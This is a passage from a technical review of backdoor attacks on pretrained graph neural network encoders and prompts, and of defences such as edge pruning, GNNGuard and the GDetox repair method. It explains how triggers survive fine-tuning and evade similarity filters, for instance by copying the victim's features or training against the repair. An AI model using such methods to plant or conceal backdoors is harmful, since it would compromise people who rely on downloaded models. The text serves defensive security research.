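The test may also have been too mild to threaten the better attacks. The paper gives the learning rate, 0.001, but not the length of the fine-tuning or the clean accuracy afterwards, so a reader can't tell whether the encoder changed enough to improve the user's task. The success rate can also stay near 100% as the backdoor weakens, because a triggered node counts as a success until its margin reaches zero. For example, the rate wouldn't change if fine-tuning halved every margin.

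Since any fixed class counted as a success, the results also do not show whether triggers still led to the class the attacker wanted. An attacker who can make new queries could check this and switch to another target embedding if necessary, but one who had chosen the trigger before fine-tuning could end up with the wrong class.

### What the ablations add

The paper removed GFM-BA's three main components one at a time, using SAMGPT on Photo and Computers. Each variant faced the test that the missing component was meant to pass:

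- Without farthest point sampling, the attacker used a random target embedding and had to reach a chosen class.
- Without the adaptive generator, every victim got the same trigger, and the user removed edges between dissimilar nodes.
- Without the persistence loss, the user fine-tuned the encoder.

According to the paper, each component contributed to the property it was designed for. The third variant is better evidence for the persistence loss than the comparison with CrossBA, because the full attack and CrossBA also differ in their triggers and in whether they alter the encoder. The full attack retained 96.0% success on Photo and 98.6% on Computers, while CrossBA retained 87.4% and 91.4% without a persistence loss. The loss may improve a trigger, but much of a backdoor evidently survives in these encoders without it.

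### What the experiments let users change

The table compares the training users did after the attacker finished. Krait is missing because Song and colleagues didn't let the user change anything after the attack.

| Experiment | What the user updated | Length of training | User's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBA | Task head | 1,000 passes | A small labelled set |
| CrossBA | Prompt and task head | Not given in the main text | A few labelled examples per class |
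| TGPA | Task head, prompt or both | For GraphPrompt's head, a recalculation of the class centres | 100 labelled nodes per class |
| DTGBA | Prompt | Not comparable, because the model has no task head | Five labelled examples per class in the main tests |
| GFM-BA's fine-tuning test | Encoder, along with the model's usual adaptation | Not given | Five labelled nodes per class |
| GDetox's label-free training | Encoder | 500 passes | 5% of the data, without labels |

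The GFM-BA paper lists GCOPE among models that users adapt by fine-tuning, but doesn't make clear whether its main tests froze GCOPE's encoder. If they didn't, CrossBA's 100% success rate with GCOPE on three datasets in those tests would be further evidence that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

Apart from that uncertainty, the experiments in the table leave several common situations untested:

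- **Fine-tuning only some layers.** A user might update the last layer and freeze the rest, which would preserve any rare-word weights in the first layer.
- **Fine-tuning with plenty of labels.** Five labelled nodes per class is very little data for training a whole encoder. A user with hundreds could train for longer without overfitting, and might change the encoder much more.
- **Fine-tuning after the original GCBA attacks.** The GFM-BA paper tested only versions without real examples of the target class. The original poisoning and natural backdoor attacks might behave differently, especially since their triggers can contain many words that are rare in the user's data.
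- **Fine-tuning the encoder under a poisoned prompt.** TGPA's attacker fits the prompt and trigger to one frozen encoder. A user who updates that encoder could break the fit, even while keeping the attacker's prompt.

The last case matters most for prompts from a contractor. Lin and colleagues trained TGPA to tolerate changes to the prompt. The same method could in principle cover changes to the encoder, but the attacker would then have to anticipate changes to far more parameters than a prompt contains.

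## How can users detect or remove such a backdoor?

A backdoored encoder works normally on ordinary inputs, so a user who tests a downloaded encoder on them won't detect the backdoor. Testing for the backdoor directly would require the trigger, which only the attacker has.

Users usually lack other useful evidence. With the pretraining data, they could look for odd nodes, but Sui and colleagues assume that users never see this data. Users also rarely have a clean copy of the encoder, which would let them compare embeddings and measure the accuracy drop. Labels don't help much either. Many defences for supervised models look for training examples whose labels don't match their features, but the nodes that GCBA's attacker poisons do belong to the target class.

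### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

A user can delete edges between dissimilar nodes, hoping to remove the trigger's edge. Zhang and colleagues call this defence PreProcess, and Lyu and colleagues call it PruneG. Both took it from the same earlier work on adversarial attacks.

Zhang and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. The user deletes every edge between papers with a similarity of zero, both from the labelled data and from new inputs. This gave some protection against the crafting and natural backdoor attacks on Cora when the trigger had few flipped features, but it failed as the attacker flipped more.

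The zero threshold explains this, because the filter cuts only links between papers that have no words in common. Suppose each paper contains 20 of Cora's 1,433 words, and the attacker adds random words to an ordinary paper to make a trigger. A crafting trigger with 14 added words has 34 in total and would have no words in common with a given victim about 62% of the time. For a natural backdoor trigger with 215 added words, or 235 in total, that falls to about 3%. The filter would therefore cut most of the small triggers and almost none of the large ones. A higher threshold would catch more triggers but also cut more genuine citations. Zhang and colleagues plot only the attack success rate for this defence, so its effect on clean accuracy is unclear.

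CrossBA's attacker prepares for such a filter by making the trigger's features resemble those of the node it is attached to. With PruneG in place, CrossBA still succeeded more than 70% of the time in all five kinds of mismatch, and more than 90% when the user's data came from a different domain. The adapted versions of GCBA stayed below 50% in the domain test, but they often failed or ruined the encoder even without a defence, so we can learn little about PruneG from that comparison. A version of CrossBA without the similarity term is a better comparison, and its success rate under PruneG was significantly lower.

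PruneG also removes small groups of nodes that have become disconnected from the rest of the graph. This matters for CrossBA because the readout pools every node, so the trigger's three nodes would still contribute to the graph's embedding if the user cut only the trigger's edge.

GFM-BA and DTGBA also train their triggers to resemble the victim, so an edge filter is most useful against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

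Users can also screen inputs by deleting edges at random and checking whether the prediction changes, as *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* does for supervised models. GCBA and DTGBA both join the trigger to the victim with a single edge. If the user deletes each edge with probability 0.5 and repeats this ten times, the chance that the trigger's edge survives every time is about 0.1%, however closely the trigger resembles its victim. The prediction should then change in some runs. Clean nodes near a decision boundary will also change class, so the user would have to choose how much variation to tolerate. Sui and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison of defences for self-supervised encoders.

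### Defences for whoever trains the encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested random subsampling, a defense applied by the person who pretrains the encoder, against their poisoning attack. At a subsampling ratio of 0.6, the trainer randomly removes 40% of the nodes and masks 40% of the remaining nodes' features. The trainer repeats this to get many smaller graphs and trains the encoder on each in turn.

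As the trainer removed more of the graph, the attack's success rate fell and then rose again. Zhang and colleagues explain that moderate subsampling removes some triggers, while heavy subsampling also destroys genuine content, so even a few surviving triggers are enough for the attack to succeed. Like edge deletion, removing a victim's other neighbours also increases a surviving trigger's share of the embedding.

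They also tested GNNGuard, a graph network designed to resist adversarial attacks. It weights each edge based on the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features and prunes edges whose similarity is too low. To get around this, the attacker initialized the trigger with the victim's own features.

The paper does not specify which of GCBA's three attacks this test used. The accuracy drops on Cora, 5.6 to 8.6 points, look like those of the crafting attack. On that assumption, the table compares the attack's success rates on ordinary encoders and on GNNGuard.

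| Pretraining method | Cora (%) | CiteSeer (%) | DBLP (%) | BlogCatalog (%) | Flickr (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 96.3 → 68.0 | 97.3 → 57.5 | 100 → 95.9 | 86.5 → 88.4 | 100 → 54.8 |
| GCA | 95.6 → 52.8 | 97.2 → 57.9 | 98.2 → 100 | 88.9 → 61.9 | 100 → 100 |
| CCA-SSG | 92.5 → 78.8 | 99.2 → 58.8 | 97.2 → 98.2 | 81.8 → 87.1 | 100 → 100 |

GNNGuard apparently gave partial protection on Cora and CiteSeer, and none on DBLP. Some of the protection may come from the change in the trigger. If a victim has 20 words and the trigger has the same 20 plus 14 more, their cosine similarity is about 0.77. A genuine neighbour with 20 words, five of them shared with the victim, has a similarity of only 0.25, so GNNGuard would give the trigger more weight. But most of the trigger's words now come from the victim, and these probably help keep the victim in its own class.

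Random subsampling and GNNGuard require the defender to train the encoder, so neither suits someone who downloads a finished one. Lyu and colleagues left both out of their tests for this reason.

### How GDetox repairs an encoder

GDetox is a defence for users who download the encoder. Sui and colleagues describe it as the first defence against backdoored encoders in graph self-supervised learning. The user needs full access to the encoder's parameters and a small amount of clean, unlabelled data from their own task. Most of the experiments used 5% of the data.

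The repair uses two copies of the backdoored encoder. The user first trains one copy, the teacher, to be more robust. The user then trains the other copy, the student, to imitate some aspects of the teacher, and keeps the student.

To train the teacher, the user makes two ordinary augmented views, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and an adversarial one, $G_{\text{adv}}$. The adversarial view is the altered graph that the encoder finds hardest to match with $G_1$:

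$$G_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{G'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(G_1, G')$$

By default, the search may change edges up to a tenth of the number in the graph, and may change each feature by at most 0.5. The teacher then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(G_1, G_2) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(G_1, G_{\text{adv}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive loss and $\lambda$ is 1. This training lasts 500 passes.

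The user then freezes the teacher and trains the student for 300 passes with two losses. The attention alignment loss compares how strongly each node activates each layer. For node $v$ in layer $l$, the attention is

$$F^l_v = \frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)} \sum_i \left|f^l_{v,i}\right|^2$$

where $f^l_{v,i}$ is the node's $i$-th activation and $\deg(v)$ is its number of edges. The user collects these values for all nodes into one vector, scales it to length 1, and measures the distance between the teacher's vector and the student's.

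For example, suppose the graph is A–B–C, so the degrees are 1, 2 and 1. The teacher's activations are (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. The sums of squares are 2, 1 and 1, and weighting them by degree gives 1, 1 and 0.5. After scaling, the teacher's attention vector is about (0.67, 0.67, 0.33). If the student's activations differ only for C, where they are (0, 2), its attention vector is about (0.41, 0.41, 0.82). The distance between the two vectors is about 0.61, and training would reduce it by shrinking the student's activations for C relative to the others.

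The student's other loss compares the final embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii}) + \mu \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between dimension $i$ of the teacher's embeddings and dimension $j$ of the student's, over the same nodes. The first part makes matching dimensions agree, and the second discourages different dimensions from carrying the same information. As printed, the second part also rewards strong negative correlations. The Barlow Twins loss, on which this one is based, squares both kinds of term, which avoids this problem. The missing squares may be a typo.

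Distillation more often uses a classifier's logits. Sui and colleagues avoid this because logits depend on labels, which they believe strengthen the backdoor. When they tested logit distillation, much of the backdoor remained.

### How well GDetox worked

Sui and colleagues compared GDetox with four defences designed for supervised graph networks. BloGBaD groups test samples statistically and filters out suspicious ones. E-SAGE prunes edges using scores from an explanation tool. SimGuard trains a trigger detector with contrastive learning. DShield looks for the discrepancies that arise when an attacker changes labels. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate on Cora.

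| Defence | GCBA: accuracy / success rate (%) | GRBA: accuracy / success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 / 88.2 | 83.3 / 72.3 |
| BloGBaD | 75.5 / 23.6 | 74.5 / 20.7 |
| E-SAGE | 69.4 / 25.9 | 71.5 / 19.7 |
| SimGuard | 75.4 / 15.9 | 73.9 / 12.8 |
| DShield | 81.1 / 7.1 | 78.5 / 6.6 |
| GDetox | 83.0 / 0.4 | 81.9 / 2.2 |

GDetox did best on both measures. Across five attacks and four node-classification datasets, it kept the attack success rate at or below 3.7% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It took about six seconds on Cora and under two and a half minutes on the much larger OGB-arxiv.

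However, the comparison gives GDetox an advantage, because the other four defences were developed for supervised learning and Sui and colleagues ran them without labels. Users normally have some labels, because they need them to train a task head. DShield came close to GDetox even without labels, and might have come closer with them.

A much simpler method also did fairly well. Sui and colleagues trained a single-layer network, without labels, to score nodes and edges and prune the suspicious ones. It reduced GRBA's success rate on Cora to 7.4%, but clean accuracy was only 73.2%. It therefore seems easier to remove most of a backdoor than to remove it without harming the encoder.

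### Why does the student lose a backdoor that its teacher keeps?

The teacher keeps most of GCBA's backdoor after contrastive retraining, but the student that learns from it loses nearly all of the backdoor. Sui and colleagues also trained teachers using three other ways of altering the graph.

| How the teacher's graphs were altered | Teacher's success rate (%) | Student's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
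| Adversarial changes (GDetox) | 59.7 | 0.4 |
| Random edge deletion | 65.8 | 8.3 |
| Spectral perturbation | 68.2 | 14.6 |
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1 | 25.4 |

The students differ by 25 points, although their teachers differ by only about ten. A somewhat better teacher apparently produces a much better student, but four cases on one dataset are weak evidence.

The user has no triggers, so the student imitates the teacher only on clean nodes, and neither loss rewards it for keeping its response to the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward that response either, yet it often leaves a backdoor in place, so the lack of reward cannot be the whole explanation.

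Attention alignment is mainly responsible for removing the backdoor, while the cross-correlation loss keeps the encoder useful. Without attention alignment, GCBA's success rate after the repair was about 35% on Cora and 70% on PubMed. Without the cross-correlation loss, the success rate on Cora was only about 8%, but accuracy fell by seven points. On Flickr, leaving out this loss lowered accuracy by 23 points and didn't weaken the repair.

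Sui and colleagues say that attention alignment moves the encoder's focus from abnormal regions to normal ones. This is hard to reconcile with a repair that uses only clean data, which has no abnormal regions. Attention alignment may instead help by leaving the student free to change. The activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a sum of squares of 9, so the student can rearrange its hidden layers considerably and still match the teacher's attention. Such changes could break the path from the trigger to the target embedding, while the cross-correlation loss keeps the final embeddings of clean nodes usable. One could test this by measuring the trigger's effect on each layer during the repair.

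### Are the remaining success rates too low?

Some of the attack success rates reported for GDetox are lower than one would expect even from a clean encoder. On Flickr, the repaired encoder classified about 51% of nodes correctly. If its errors were spread equally over the other six classes, about 8% of nodes from outside the target class would be assigned to it even without a trigger, but the reported success rate for GCBA is 1.1%.

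The graph-classification results raise the same question. On IMDB-B, which has two classes, the encoder backdoored with an attack called BadGraph had an accuracy of 65.7%. If the errors were balanced, about 34% of graphs outside the target class would be misclassified into it even without the trigger. The reported attack success rate was 39.0% before the repair and 1.5% afterwards. Taken literally, these figures mean that the attack had little effect and that the repair also prevented ordinary errors, which is hard to explain.

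These figures would make sense if Sui and colleagues had excluded inputs that the classifier gets wrong without a trigger, which would make their measure a flipping rate, but their definition doesn't mention this. Strongly unbalanced errors could also explain some of the results. The drop from 88.2% to 0.4% on Cora is too large for this uncertainty to matter much, but small differences between defences are less reliable. Testing a clean encoder would have settled the question.

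### What the user needs for a repair

With 1% of the downstream data, GDetox left GRBA's success rate at 11.7% on Cora, 9.3% on PubMed and 10.7% on Flickr. With 9% of the data, the rate on Cora was 0.2%. Cora has 2,708 papers, so 1% is about 27 papers and 9% is about 244. The papers need no labels, so most users should be able to collect a few hundred easily.

Ensuring that the data are clean may be harder. If anyone can join the network, the attacker may attach triggers before the user collects the data. Contrastive training on triggered nodes could then reinforce the backdoor instead of weakening it. Sui and colleagues assume clean data throughout.

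Choosing the settings is also difficult. Some of them greatly affect the backdoor's success rate, which Sui and colleagues could measure because they knew the trigger. When they reduced the weight of attention alignment from 1 to 0.1, GCBA's success rate on Cora was between 17% and 35%, depending on the weight of the other loss. When they allowed only very small adversarial changes, it was 15.2%. A real user would see only the clean accuracy, which can look normal while the backdoor survives. For one setting, Sui and colleagues recommend maximising the distance between benign and malicious neurons, but a user doesn't know which neurons are malicious.

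A user could get around this by planting a backdoor in a spare copy of the encoder, tuning GDetox until it removes that backdoor, and using the same settings on the real copy. Whether this works depends on how well a repair carries over from one attack to another. In one such test, Sui and colleagues trained the backdoored model with GCBA and evaluated the defence on two other attacks, which succeeded 1.8% and 4.6% of the time. The paper's text gives an upper limit of 0.46%, which is ten times too low, but even the higher figures are encouraging.

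### Attacks that may get past the repair

Sui and colleagues tested seven attacks, but not CrossBA or GFM-BA. CrossBA also makes triggered inputs share one embedding, so GDetox might well break it. But CrossBA's attacker controls all of pretraining and could prepare for the repair. They could, for instance, run GDetox on copies of the encoder and train the trigger to work on all of them, much as GFM-BA's attacker does with noisy copies.

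GFM-BA and GCBA's natural backdoor leave the encoder unchanged, so there is no planted behaviour to remove. Repairing the encoder might still stop a trigger fitted closely to its original parameters. But GFM-BA's triggers are meant to tolerate such changes, and natural triggers on Cora worked nearly as well on encoders pretrained differently. The repaired encoder would also need to stay private, because an attacker with a copy could search it for a new trigger.

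Sui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might make attention alignment less effective by designing triggers whose attention patterns look like those of benign inputs, a problem they leave to future work. They also point out that GDetox needs the encoder's hidden activations, so it can't help someone who only receives embeddings from an online service.

### What to do about an untrusted prompt

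GDetox does not address backdoors in prompts, since an attack such as TGPA leaves the encoder clean. Inspecting the prompt is also unlikely to help, because the prompt is just a set of learned numbers and the attacker keeps the poisoned graph.

Replacing only the task head is not enough, because TGPA usually still works with a head that the user has built. It is safer to replace both the prompt and the head with newly trained ones, which is easy if the user has enough labels. This should not reduce accuracy, since clean prompts were about as accurate as poisoned ones or slightly better in tests by Lin and colleagues. However, a clean prompt would not protect against a trigger that works on the encoder alone.

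Users with very few labels have more reason to rely on someone else's prompt. They could get prompts from two independent suppliers and check by hand any input that the two resulting classifiers label differently. But if both classifiers were right 74% of the time and made independent errors, they would disagree on about 44% of clean inputs. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the share would be lower, but probably still too high to check by hand. This works better for tasks with high accuracy, or for a few important decisions.

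### What can graph defences borrow from images?

GDetox adapts an idea from image models, where defenders use a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model to guide the original. According to Zhang and colleagues, distillation also easily mitigates Saha and colleagues' clean-label attack on contrastive image encoders.

Sui and colleagues argue that the image version ignores a graph's structure, so they weight each node's attention by its number of edges. They do not report a test without this weighting, and the weighting may protect the wrong nodes. Nodes with few neighbours are the easiest for a trigger to take over, but the alignment loss gives them the least weight. Equal weights, or larger weights for nodes with few edges, would be worth testing.

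Another approach from images is to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers published in 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that sends inputs to each class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, the model probably has a backdoor. A graph user could adapt the search from GCBA's natural backdoor attack to look for a trigger node that sends most inputs to a given class, then count how many features they had to flip. The user's own task head supplies the classes, so they would not need to guess the attacker's target embedding.

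Clean graph encoders also have triggers, so finding one doesn't show that an encoder was backdoored. In Zhang and colleagues' results for BlogCatalog with GRACE, the natural backdoor and the crafting attack succeeded equally often, but the natural backdoor was allowed 15 times as many flipped features. A backdoored encoder may therefore need fewer flips, but the user would have to know how many a clean encoder of the same kind needs. They could find out by pretraining a few encoders on public graphs, but that would mean doing some of the work that downloading an encoder was supposed to save.
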